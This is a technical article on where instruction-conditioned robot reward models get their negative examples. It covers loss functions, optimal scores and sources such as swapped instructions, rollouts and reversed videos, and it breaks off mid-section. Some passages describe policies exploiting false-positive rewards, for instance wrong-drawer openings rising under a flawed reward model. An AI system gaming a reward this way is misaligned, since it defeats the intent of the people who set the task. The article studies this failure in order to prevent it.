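# Where reward models that follow instructions get their negative examples

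## What an instruction-conditioned reward model is and why it needs negatives

An instruction-conditioned reward model is a learned function that takes an instruction and a record of an agent's behaviour, and scores how well the behaviour satisfies the instruction. Most current examples come from robotics, where researchers usually start from a large neural network already trained on images and text. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such evaluators, including those that take a goal image or a demonstration instead of a sentence.

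The scores serve as the rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. The agent follows a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into its next action, and receives a reward after every step or at the end of an attempt. Training then adjusts the policy to increase its expected total reward.

For a single task, a programmer can write the reward rule by hand, for example 1 if the drawer is out by more than five centimetres and 0 otherwise. A robot that takes commands in ordinary language needs such a rule for every command anyone might give it. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, point out that writing all these rules by hand amounts to writing a full interpreter for the instruction language, one that can check any sentence against the state of the world. They propose learning the reward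 from examples instead.

An instruction-conditioned reward model gives a score R(b, l), from 0 to 1, to behaviour b under instruction l. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) tests one such model, LOReL, on a desk with two drawers and a stapler on top. If a person tells a robot arm mounted over this desk to "open the left drawer", the score should be close to 1 if the arm pulls out the left drawer, and close to 0 if it pulls out the right one or shoves the stapler aside. Under the instruction "move the stapler", the same shove should score close to 1. The model therefore has to judge each behaviour together with the instruction, because no single ranking of behaviours fits both instructions.

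### What goes into the model and where its score goes

Systems differ in how much of the behaviour they give the reward model, and this limits the instructions it can judge. AGILE, the system of Bahdanau and colleagues, gives it a single state of a small grid world. In the desk example, that would be one photograph, and a photograph of an open left drawer looks the same whether the robot opened the drawer or found it open. LOReL gives the model the first image and the current one, so it can tell these two cases apart. It can also judge a command like "move right", whose meaning depends on where the arm started. Two images still cannot show whether the robot closed a drawer slowly.

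The model needs the video to do this. ReWiND (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) takes all frames up to the current moment and returns a new score after each frame. RoboReward (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) takes the video of a finished attempt and returns one grade, from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion.

The score can then do two jobs, which Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, set out formally. In training, the procedure searches for the policy π whose behaviour earns the highest average score under the instruction:

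$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi}\big[R(b, l)\big]$$

At run time, the policy stays fixed. It proposes several actions, the reward model scores the predicted outcome of each, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. LOReL fits this second use because it plans by scoring predicted outcomes and doesn't train a policy by trial and error.

A score can be turned into a reward in different ways during training. AGILE gives the policy a reward of 1 at each step where the reward model estimates the probability of a match to be above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. ReWiND uses the score as the reward at each step and adds a bonus for success, which a human supervisor signalled in its experiments. RoboReward gives a single reward at the end of the episode.

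The quality of that number can greatly affect how well a robot learns, as Lee and colleagues found when they trained a real arm to follow the instruction "pull the drawer out". The starting policy succeeded in 10% of 20 trials. After training on rewards from a human observer, it succeeded in 90%. The success rate was 80% with rewards from RoboReward's larger model and 45% with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for reasoning about robots. The learning algorithm and the number of training steps were the same each time. Although 20 trials is a small sample, the difference between the two models' results is large.

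### Why matching pairs are not enough

Training data for these models comes mostly from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task, and someone attaches a sentence describing it. Open X-Embodiment, which has about a million robot recordings from many laboratories, consists of such demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues gave every recording they took from it the top grade. Robots also fail in laboratories, but robot policies are usually trained to imitate experts, and Tian and colleagues observe that the people who assemble datasets for that purpose filter out the failures.

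The learner therefore has plenty of pairs in which behaviour and instruction match, called positives, and few or none in which they do not. The obvious thing to do with positives is to push their scores up, by minimising

$$L_{+} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(b,l)\sim P}\big[\log R(b,l)\big]$$

where P is the collection of matching pairs. The smallest possible value of this loss is zero, and a model that answers "match" to everything reaches it, because log 1 = 0. Such a model has a perfect training record and knows nothing about drawers. A robot trained on its output would earn full reward for opening the left drawer, for shoving the stapler and for sitting still, so the training procedure would have no reason to prefer one policy to another.

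The problem is older than robot reward models. *word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014) identifies it in the mathematics of word2vec, a program that learns numerical representations of words from the words that occur near them. If the model is trained only on pairs that do occur together, it has a trivial solution in which every pair gets probability 1. Negative sampling prevents this by adding random pairs and assuming that they are all wrong.

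A network pretrained on images and text need not collapse into the constant answer, since it has already learned something about what a drawer is. But a loss computed on positives alone can be minimized without using that knowledge, and an experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that the network can lose some of it. On their five-point scale, a four-billion-parameter model had an average error of 1.03 before any training on robot rewards. Training it on demonstrations, all graded 5, and a smaller set of human-scored attempts from one robot platform, including failures, raised the error to 1.45. Adding negatives made from the demonstrations to the training data reduced it to 0.85.

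The human-scored failures helped on their own platform, where the model trained without the generated negatives did as well as the one trained with them. The model trained without them did worse on the other robots, for which it had seen only top grades. The comparison somewhat overstates the full mixture's advantage, because the procedure that generated the extra training negatives also generated the failures in those parts of the test.

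### How negatives enter the loss

The standard repair adds a second term. A negative is a pair that carries the label "non-matching", and with N for the collection of negatives the binary cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(b,l)\sim P}\big[\log R(b,l)\big]\; -\;\mathbb{E}_{(b,l)\sim N}\big[\log\big(1 - R(b,l)\big)\big]$$

The first term falls as the scores of positives rise towards 1, and the second falls as the scores of negatives drop towards 0. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 on a positive and 2.30 on a negative. A model that always outputs 1 now has an infinite loss. The best constant output is 0.5, which gives a total loss of about 1.39, and to get a lower loss the model must distinguish positives from negatives. Both AGILE and LOReL use this loss. (The LOReL paper prints it without the minus signs, so that version would be maximised.) A model trained this way is a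 discriminator, a classifier whose output serves as the reward.

Other systems train the model to estimate progress, and there the constant answer has a close relative. ReWiND sets the target for frame t of a successful video with T frames at t/T, so that the score should climb evenly to 1. If all videos have the same number of frames, a model can meet every target by counting frames, without regard to the instruction or to anything in the picture. Zhang and colleagues took this risk seriously enough to mark the position of the first frame only, so that the network could not read progress off the frame numbers. Negatives enter their loss as videos of something else, with a target of zero throughout:

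$$L_{\text{progress}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R(o_{1:t}, l) - \tfrac{t}{T}\Big)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t}, l)^2$$

Here o₁:ₜ stands for the frames up to t, and "other" marks the unrelated video. For a frame counter, the first sum is zero and the second is 3.85 on ten-frame videos.

The remaining common loss works by comparison. The model receives an instruction and two videos and has to predict which video satisfies the instruction better, and the negative enters as the losing side. Often each video gets a score u of its own, and the logistic function σ turns the difference into a probability, an arrangement called the Bradley–Terry model:

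$$L_{\text{comparison}} = -\log \sigma\big(u(b_{\text{win}}, l) - u(b_{\text{lose}}, l)\big)$$

A model that scores everything equally assigns each comparison a probability of one half and has a loss of 0.69, so a constant score is never the best answer. A comparison also requires less information than a progress target, because it only records that a fumbled attempt was worse than a clean one, not how far the fumbled attempt got.

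*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model jointly on a comparison loss, a progress loss and a frame-by-frame success loss. When it pairs an instruction with a video of a different task, it sets that video's progress target to zero and labels it the worse video in the comparison.

Some reward models learned from video don't need negatives. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes one that learns only from successful demonstrations. It predicts the change a successful step would cause, then scores the actual step by how closely it matches that prediction. The correct prediction differs from step to step, so the model can't fit the data by always giving the same answer. Models that classify, compare or estimate progress from an instruction lack this safeguard.

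### Five places to get a negative

Suppose we want to collect negatives for "open the left drawer" in the desk example. The table gives one example from each source in use. Every row ends with that instruction and the label "non-matching".

| Source | Where the behaviour comes from | Where the instruction comes from | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped instruction | A recording in which the robot moves the stapler | Another recording, in which the robot opens the left drawer | An assumption: different instructions mean different tasks |
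| Near-miss instruction | A recording in which the robot opens the right drawer | A language model, which changes "right" to "left" in the recording's own instruction | The new wording contradicts the video; a second model may check this |
| Altered recording | A success at opening the left drawer, played backwards so that the drawer ends up shut | The recording's own instruction | The edit undoes the success |
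| The policy's own attempt | The robot in training, which on this try bumps into the stapler | The command it was trying to carry out | An assumption: a robot in training mostly fails |
| Recorded failure | A stored attempt in which the gripper slips off the left handle | The command for that attempt | A person or a simulator judged the outcome |

The first kind is also called a mismatched pair. A near-miss, or hard negative, differs from a success in only one or a few details, so superficial cues are not enough to identify it. Changing the instruction can produce a near-miss, but a recorded failure can also be one, for example if the gripper lets go a moment too soon. The policy's own attempts are often called rollouts.

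### Two meanings of "false negative"

Two rows of the table rest on assumptions that sometimes fail. Suppose the recording chosen for a swap shows the robot opening the left drawer, and its original annotator wrote "pull out the drawer on the left". The wording differs from "open the left drawer", so the pair becomes a negative even though the behaviour satisfies the instruction. Nair and colleagues call such pairs false negatives and accept some of them. Bahdanau and colleagues use the same term for cases where the robot in training succeeds but its success is added to the negatives. In both papers the error is in the training data, and the unambiguous name for it is a false-negative label.

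Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, use "false negative" in a different sense, to mean that a trained reward model fails to reward correct behaviour. This false-negative reward is an error in the model's output. Lee and colleagues give an example from their drawer task, in which the arm pulled the drawer open but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 graded the attempt 2 out of 5. When the model was asked to describe the video, its description ended with the gripper in front of the handle, before the drawer had moved.

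The two errors can be connected, since enough false-negative labels will lower the scores of real successes. They can also occur separately. A few wrong labels may have little effect on a model, and a model trained on correct labels may still fail to detect when the drawer opens, which relabelling the data would not fix.

The opposite mistake is a false-positive reward, a high score for behaviour that does not satisfy the instruction. On another attempt at the same task, the same Gemini model gave a grade of 5 out of 5 even though the arm never got hold of the handle and the drawer stayed shut. Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives. An agent that misses a deserved reward can still use its other rewards to guide its search, whereas an agent that receives an undeserved one acts as if it were closer to the goal than it is and must later redo the work.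 When they trained agents on artificial rewards containing one kind of error or the other, false positives lowered the final score more. Their tests used games in which real rewards are rare, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a robot at a desk.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a close parallel, however. A simulated robot was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with Robometer as the reward. Robometer scored opening the upper drawer as highly as opening the middle one. During training, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, and the rate of wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 points.

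## How the negatives determine what the reward measures

The score that minimises cross-entropy for a pair of behaviour and instruction depends on how often the pair occurs among the positives compared with the negatives. A discriminator would therefore score the same drawer opening differently if its negatives came from another source, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

### The best possible score

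Let p⁺(b, l) be the probability of drawing behaviour b with instruction l from the positives, and p⁻(b, l) the probability of drawing the same pair from the negatives. If the two classes are equally large and the discriminator gives the pair a score of D, the pair adds this much to the loss:

$$-\,p^{+}(b,l)\log D\;-\;p^{-}(b,l)\log(1-D)$$

The derivative with respect to D is zero where p⁺/D = p⁻/(1 − D). Solving for D gives the best possible score, whose log-odds have an even simpler form:

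$$D^{*}(b,l)=\frac{p^{+}(b,l)}{p^{+}(b,l)+p^{-}(b,l)},\qquad \log\frac{D^{*}}{1-D^{*}}=\log\frac{p^{+}(b,l)}{p^{-}(b,l)}$$

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proved this for two networks, one that generates images and one that learns to tell them from real ones. The proof doesn't depend on the data being images. If a pair of instruction and behavior appears 30 times among 10,000 positives and 10 times among 10,000 negatives, its best score is 30/(30 + 10), or 0.75. If it appears 90 times in a different set of 10,000 negatives, its best score is 0.25, even though the robot did the same thing under the same instruction.

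Statisticians have used this dependence on purpose. Gutmann and Hyvärinen's *Noise-contrastive estimation* (2010) introduced a way to learn a distribution by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. Their longer paper, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012), explains that the classifier describes the data relative to the noise. Because they choose the noise and know its formula, they can correct for it and recover the distribution of the data. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of failed drawer openings, so the reward from a model trained with them as negatives remains relative to those failures.

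The number of negatives also affects the score. With ν negatives for every positive, the best score becomes p⁺/(p⁺ + νp⁻), which lowers all log-odds by log ν. This doesn't change any ranking, but it matters in a system like AGILE, which gives a reward only when the score is above 0.5. With three negatives per positive, the 0.75 above would become exactly 0.5, and AGILE would give no reward.

The negatives remain the reference under other losses. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that the best score under the Bradley–Terry comparison loss is again the log ratio of positives to negatives, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. For a squared-error progress loss like ReWiND's, the best output is the average progress target multiplied by D*.

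### Swapped instructions measure association

Suppose each negative joins a randomly chosen recording to the instruction of another randomly chosen recording. Behaviour and instruction are then independent in the negatives, so p⁻(b, l) = p(b)p(l), and the log-odds become

$$\log\frac{p(b,l)}{p(b)\,p(l)}=\log\frac{p(l\mid b)}{p(l)}$$

This quantity is the pointwise mutual information between behaviour and instruction. The right-hand side measures how much more probable the instruction becomes once the behaviour is known. If an instruction is already very common, its probability cannot rise much, so even a perfect match gets a small reward.

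In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recordings, 900 show a robot opening a drawer under the instruction "open the drawer" and 100 show it closing the drawer under "close the drawer". The table gives the expected counts for 1,000 negatives under two ways of drawing the new instruction.

| Video | Instruction | Positives | Negatives, any instruction allowed | Best score | Negatives, identical instruction excluded | Best score |
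|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens | "open" | 900 | 810 | 0.53 | 0 | 1 |
| Closes | "close" | 100 | 10 | 0.91 | 0 | 1 |
| Opens | "close" | 0 | 90 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Closes | "open" | 0 | 90 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

When any instruction can be drawn for a negative, a correct match scores 1/(1 + p(l)), which is 1/1.9 (about 0.53) for opening, the common task, and 1/1.1 (about 0.91) for the rare one. Opening scores low because 810 of the negatives are correct matches whose own instruction was drawn again, so their negative labels are false. The ranking under each instruction is still right, but a correct opening exceeds a threshold of 0.5 by only 0.03. With two negatives per positive, it would score 0.36 and receive no reward.

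Excluding identical instructions corrects both scores but introduces a bias toward the more common instruction. The word "close" now appears in 100 positives and 900 negatives, so a model can get 90% of the labels right without using the video, by answering "match" to "open" and "no match" to "close". With the unrestricted draw, a video that fits both commands equally well, perhaps because the arm hides the drawer, scores 0.5 under either command, which fairly reflects the uncertainty. With the exclusion, the same video scores 0.9 under "open" and 0.1 under "close". Sampling the two tasks equally often before making the swaps removes this bias. In a dataset with thousands of evenly spread tasks, the two ways of drawing hardly differ, since a video of a task that makes up 0.1% of the recordings scores 0.999 under its own instruction even with repeats allowed.

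A popular variant uses many negatives at once. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced the InfoNCE loss, which trains the model to pick the one true match from among random alternatives. The paper shows that the best score is proportional to the same ratio, however many alternatives there are. But *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss leaves the factor of proportionality arbitrary, so it can depend on whatever stays fixed while the alternatives vary.

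For a reward model, it therefore matters whether the negatives are videos or instructions. When the loss compares videos under one instruction, the free factor is the same for every video and cannot change their order. If it instead compares instructions for one video, each video can have its own factor, so the loss does not determine which of two videos ranks higher under "open the drawer", which is the comparison a policy needs. Ryu and colleagues add sets that contain no true match, which determines the factor. Binary cross-entropy has no such free factor.

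### Policy rollouts measure the distance to the expert

The negatives can also come from the policy in training. The standard method is generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, from Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Its discriminator looks at a state s and an action a, and the positives are the state-action pairs in an expert's demonstrations. Ho and Ermon give the policy's pairs the high scores. With the labels turned round to match the convention used here, the objective is

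$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

where π_E is the expert's policy and H(π) is an entropy term that rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. Training alternates between the two players. The policy acts for a while, the discriminator takes a step towards telling its behaviour from the expert's, and the policy takes a step towards behaviour that the discriminator scores as expert. The best discriminator is ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), where ρ counts how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less. GAIL was built for one task at a time. AGILE adds the instruction and drops the actions, so that Bahdanau and colleagues reward what the agent achieves and leave open how it gets there.

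This score changes while the robot learns. Suppose the discriminator's only input is whether the drawer is open, and the drawer is open in 50% of the expert's recorded states and 5% of the policy's. An open drawer then scores 0.5/0.55, or 0.91. Once the policy has the drawer open as often as the expert, the score is 0.5. If the policy gets faster and has it open 60% of the time, the score drops to 0.45, so the robot gets less reward for an open drawer because it has become better at opening it.

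A discriminator fully trained against a perfect imitator outputs 0.5 for everything the imitator or the expert does. This flat score is the right outcome for imitation, because there is nothing left to correct, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the discriminator as a reward model.

Mixing in older negatives slows the change in the reward. Ma and colleagues train a student language model to imitate a teacher's answers, and take half of each batch of negatives from earlier versions of the student. In their worked example, the teacher gives answers of type A 80% of the time and type B 20%, while the student does the reverse. With only fresh negatives, A's log-score is 2.77 above B's. If earlier students gave the two types equally often, the mixture reduces the gap to 2.01. A still scores higher, but the reward depends less on any single version of the student.

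Freezing the discriminator stops the movement, and the result then depends on how the policy uses the score. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) train image generators to maximise the log ratio minus a penalty for departing from the model that supplied the negatives. With the right weight on the penalty, the optimum multiplies each output's probability under that model by its ratio, which gives exactly the distribution of the real data.

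The same arithmetic applies if experts open a drawer by its handle in 80% of demonstrations and by its edge in 20%, while the starting policy uses the handle in 40% of attempts, the edge in 1%, and otherwise fails. The ratios of expert to starting-policy frequency are 2 for the handle and 20 for the edge. With the penalty, the new policy uses the handle 0.40 × 2 = 80% of the time and the edge 0.01 × 20 = 20%, just as the experts do. Without it, the policy that maximises the average score always pulls the edge, because using the edge most distinguishes experts from the starting policy. GAIL avoids this by retraining, because as the policy uses the edge more, the edge becomes common among the negatives and its score falls.

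The reward is easier to interpret when positives and negatives both come from one fixed policy and differ only in whether the attempt succeeded. *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a discriminator on such data to choose among the actions a robot policy proposes. By Bayes' rule, the ratio then equals the odds of success after a given action divided by the policy's overall odds of success. If the policy succeeds 20% of the time overall and 50% of the time after a given action, the ratio is 4 and the best score is 0.8. Here the reward does measure success, but relative to the policy's overall success rate.

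### Inverse reinforcement learning has negatives too

Some methods learn a reward from demonstrations without any set of negatives. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an expert takes a trajectory τ with a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward:

$$p_\theta(\tau\mid l)=\frac{\exp r_\theta(\tau,l)}{Z_\theta(l)}$$

where θ stands for the parameters of the reward function and Z adds up exp r over every trajectory the agent could take. Training makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. Because of Z, the trick of scoring everything highly does not work: adding a constant to every trajectory's reward raises the top and the bottom of the fraction equally. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, apply this method to instructions and update the reward in the direction

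$$\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho^{\mathcal D}(s,a)-\rho^{*}_\theta(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a,l)$$

Here ρ^𝒟 is how often the demonstrations visit a state and action, and ρ*_θ is how often the best policy under the current reward would visit them. The first term raises the reward where the expert went, and the second, which comes from Z, lowers it where that policy would go. The policy's visits are implicit negatives because nobody collects or labels them, but they lower the reward just as policy rollouts do. If the current reward for "go to the cup" is high beside the sink, the computed policy walks to the sink but the demonstrations don't, so the reward there falls.

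When the two visit counts agree, the update is zero and the reward keeps the values that made them agree, whereas a GAIL discriminator flattens at that point. Fu and colleagues tested whether this difference matters in simulated houses, with commands such as "go to X" and "move X to Y". They computed the best policy under each learned reward exactly, so that the results would depend only on the quality of the reward. On the training tasks, their method and a GAIL version with the same exact solver both succeeded 66.9% of the time. On new tasks in familiar houses, their method succeeded 51.9% of the time and GAIL 49.8%. In new houses, the rates were 36.4% for their method and 28.3% for GAIL.

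According to the paper, GAIL's discriminator carries over less well to a new house because it does not correspond to the true reward. The gap in new houses fits that explanation, but each figure averages only three runs, and a model trained directly on the true rewards reached 65.7% there. Some false-positive rewards remained despite the implicit negatives. A common error was rewarding the agent for reaching the destination while it still held the object it was supposed to put down.

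The method also takes a lot of computation, because it has to solve for the best policy before each update. Fu and colleagues could do this only because they had a complete map of every training house. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2020) instead uses an adversarial procedure and a model that generates new goals and relabels trajectories with them.

### Reversed recordings measure the direction of change

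Take a model that, like LOReL, sees an earlier image s and a later image s′. Playing the recordings backwards produces negatives in which the two have changed places, so p⁻(s, s′, l) = p⁺(s′, s, l), and the log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p^{+}(s,s',l)}{p^{+}(s',s,l)}$$

The score now measures how much more often the change happens in this direction than in reverse under the same instruction. The best scores for a pair and its reversal always add up to 1, so a robot that sits still scores exactly 0.5. So does any motion that the recordings contain equally often in both directions, such as wiping a table from side to side.

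Physics has an exact version of this result. Seif, Hafezi and Jarzynski (2019), in *Machine learning the thermodynamic arrow of time*, simulated small systems and trained classifiers to tell recordings of a process from backwards recordings of the opposite process. The best possible estimate that a recording runs forwards is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(W-\Delta F)/k_BT}}$$

where W is the work done on the system, ΔF is the change in its free energy, and k_BT is the scale of thermal energy at temperature T. The difference W − ΔF is the work that the process dissipates, and no other detail of the recording matters. In one simulation, a moving trap drags a particle along. If the trap moves fast, the particle lags behind it and the direction is obvious. If the trap moves slowly, the process is nearly reversible and the best classifier can do little better than a coin toss.

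The direction of motion alone doesn't identify the task. Suppose the recordings show a robot opening left-hand and right-hand drawers, each with the correct instruction. In every reversed recording a drawer closes, so the rule "a drawer opened" perfectly separates the original recordings from the reversed ones. A model that follows this rule gives full reward for opening the right-hand drawer when the instruction is "open the left drawer".

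### Other features can replace the intended one

Split what the model sees into the feature that matters, x, and everything else, z. The ratio splits as well:

$$\frac{p^{+}(x,z)}{p^{-}(x,z)}=\frac{p^{+}(x)}{p^{-}(x)}\cdot\frac{p^{+}(z\mid x)}{p^{-}(z\mid x)}$$

If x has the same distribution in both classes, the first factor is 1 and x by itself earns no reward, however important it is to the person who gave the instruction. For example, if every recording, positive or negative, shows a robot handling the furniture gently, the robot earns no reward for gentleness itself. Park and colleagues encounter a mild form of this problem within single attempts. Successful and failed attempts look much alike while the arm moves through free space, so the discriminator learns little from those steps. The researchers therefore give more weight to steps where the policy's proposed actions disagree.

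The second factor causes the opposite problem. If z differs between the classes, the model rewards it whether or not anyone intended that. Suppose a person recorded all the demonstrations in daylight and the robot practised at night with the lamps on. A model that uses only the lighting can bring the loss close to zero. A model that uses the drawer can do the same, but the loss gives no reason to prefer it.

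The speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues suggest how much harm this can do. They trained a model to pick the true continuation of a recording from a set that also contained wrong ones, then tested how well its internal features identified speech sounds. Accuracy was 57.3% when all the wrong continuations came from other recordings by a mix of speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. A likely reason is that with mixed speakers, the model can rule out many wrong continuations by the change of voice, so it needs to learn less about what the person is saying.

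Beltran-Velez and colleagues raise the same worry about images, where a discriminator may separate real from generated pictures by irrelevant artefacts. They give the discriminator only the output of a frozen network that has already learned general visual features. This removes the artefacts that the frozen network ignores, but the discriminator could still use a lamp, because the network would detect it as a visual feature.

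Better negatives address the problem more directly by making the unwanted feature equally common in both classes. Gutmann and Hyvärinen advise choosing noise that resembles the data, because a classifier can separate very different noise from the data without learning much about the data's structure. The same reasoning supports using near-misses as negatives for a reward model.

### Where neither class has data

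The formula for D* is undefined where p⁺ and p⁻ are both zero. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator need not be defined there. A neural network still outputs a number, which depends on how the network extrapolates from its training data.

Swapped instructions leave a large gap of this kind. If every recording is a completed demonstration, every positive and negative shows a finished task, so the training data contains no video in which the gripper reaches the left handle and stops. A model can often separate the training pairs just by detecting which object the arm approaches, and a model that has learned to do this will probably give the unfinished attempt a high score.

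Such errors may never show up on a test set of ordinary recordings, but a policy trained on the reward searches for any output that scores high. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of failure that the training data do not cover, and each has an independent 1% chance of a score above 0.9. The model is then right about 99% of them, but the chance that at least one gets such a score is over 99.99%, and the policy needs to find only one. This figure is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and real policies do not search everywhere, but more search does make the policy more likely to find a mistake.

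Choosing among a few actions at run time is safer in this respect. Park and colleagues' discriminator scores proposals from the same frozen policy whose attempts it was trained on, so most proposals should resemble its training data. When the policy is learning, fresh rollouts keep the negatives up to date with its behavior. Once the robot starts stopping at the handle, for example, those attempts become negatives and their score falls. Swapped and reversed recordings come from a fixed collection, so they don't change as the policy's behavior does.

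## Mismatched pairs: swapping instructions between recordings

Swapping is the easiest way to get negatives because it needs no new robot time or human labelling, only recordings that people have already described. Each negative pairs a recording with the instruction from another, so 1,000 recordings with one instruction each give up to 999,000 negatives. LOReL and ReWiND both get some of their negatives this way.

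### Drawing one wrong instruction

The simplest rule is to draw the wrong instruction at random from the whole dataset. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) used it in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* to train LEARN, a reward model for the video game Montezuma's Revenge. They cut 20 recordings of human play into 2,708 overlapping three-second clips and paid people to write instructions for them. Removing the worst answers left 6,870 instructions.

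LEARN's input is an instruction and a list of how often the player used each of the game's 18 actions, with no pictures. Some negatives pair the action counts with a different, randomly chosen instruction, and others pair the instruction with random counts. The random counts are probably easy to spot. Ten of the 18 actions together make up less than 1% of the training data, so if the random counts are spread evenly over all 18, they look unlike human play under any instruction.

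The trained model outputs the probability p_R that the actions fit the instruction and the probability p_U that they do not. With φ = p_R − p_U, the agent's extra reward at step t is

$$\gamma\,\phi_t-\phi_{t-1}$$

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The agent therefore gains when its actions come to fit the instruction better and loses when they fit it worse. Averaged over 15 tasks, an agent with this reward completed 1,529 episodes in 500,000 steps, against 903 for an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal. It had trouble with instructions that contained the word "jump", possibly because people use that word for jumping left, right and straight up.

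*Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) replaces the action counts with 15 frames from each clip. Frames show which room the character is in, so a model can reject many random instructions by the room alone. The paper's version, Ext-LEARN, takes the wrong instruction from another section of the same recording. This makes the room a less reliable clue, but it can still help because the recordings average about three minutes, long enough for a player to pass through several rooms.

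It also brings a new risk of labeling matching pairs as mismatched. The clips last 150 frames and start about 68 frames apart, so each one shares more than half its frames with the next, and an instruction for one may well fit the other. Agents trained with Ext-LEARN completed about 1,760 episodes, compared with roughly 1,500 for LEARN, but Cao and colleagues also changed the inputs and the language encoder, so the comparison does not show whether the negatives helped. *LACMA* (2023), which trains an agent to follow step-by-step instructions, combines both rules by taking negatives from other steps of the same task and from other tasks.

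### Using every other pair in the batch

A neural network usually learns from a small group of examples at a time, called a batch. Contrastive training scores every behaviour in the batch against every instruction in it. With B matching pairs, this gives B² scores, of which B belong to true matches and the other B² − B serve as negatives. The usual loss applies InfoNCE in both directions:

$$L_{\text{contrastive}}=-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{u(b_i,l_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{u(b_j,l_i)}}+\log\frac{e^{u(b_i,l_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{u(b_i,l_j)}}\right]$$

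The first fraction is the model's probability of picking the right behaviour for instruction i, and the second is its probability of picking the right instruction for behaviour i. A model that scores everything equally has a loss of log 64, or 4.16, on a batch of 64. Either half of the loss alone would leave the same free factor in the scores as InfoNCE. Together they leave only one factor, shared by all pairs, so with enough data the loss determines which of two videos ranks higher.

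The loss lowers the score of each wrong pair in proportion to that pair's share of the sum in the denominator. Suppose that in a row of 64 pairs, the true match and one wrong pair both score 5, while the other 62 score 0. The high-scoring wrong pair then has 41% of the sum and each of the others 0.3%. Most of the learning comes from the few wrong pairs that the model scores highest, which is useful as long as their labels are right.

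*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained MineCLIP, a reward model for the game Minecraft, this way. The positives were 640,000 short YouTube clips, each paired with what the narrator was saying during it. Each of eight processors handled 64 pairs at once, so every clip had 63 wrong transcripts as negatives, or 511 if the processors shared their batches.

MineCLIP also uses wrong instructions when it computes the reward. For the task "shear a sheep", it compares the agent's latest 16 frames with that instruction and with others such as "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". If it gives the right instruction a probability P among N candidates, the reward is

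$$r=\max\left(P-\tfrac{1}{N},\,0\right)$$

With four candidates, a video that fits all of them equally well gets a reward of 0, and one with P = 0.7 gets 0.45. Agents trained with this subtraction milked a cow in 64.5% of attempts, compared with 8.6% for agents trained on P alone.

*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same loss to actions. Its model, CoVer, scores short sequences of planned movements so that a robot can choose the best one before it moves. The negatives are movements from other examples in the batch. Kwok and colleagues preferred these to invented wrong movements, which often look unrealistic, and to labelled failures, which cost too much. Increasing the batch from 2,048 to 8,192 examples made CoVer better at picking the recorded movement out of 64 candidates, and the final model used batches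 of 32,768.

In simulated tasks with unfamiliar and distracting objects, CoVer raised a robot policy's average success rate from 29.7% to 61.0%. Retraining the policy on rephrased instructions reached 48.7% and took about four times as much computation. Part of CoVer's gain may come from choosing from 40 candidates at every decision, five for each of eight phrasings of the instruction.

### Contrastive training compared with binary classification

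In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) compared a contrastive reward model with a binary classifier in the style of LOReL. They trained both on roughly 1,600 successful videos of 40 tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm exercises. The contrastive model used about 1,300 failed attempts as negatives in addition to swapped instructions.

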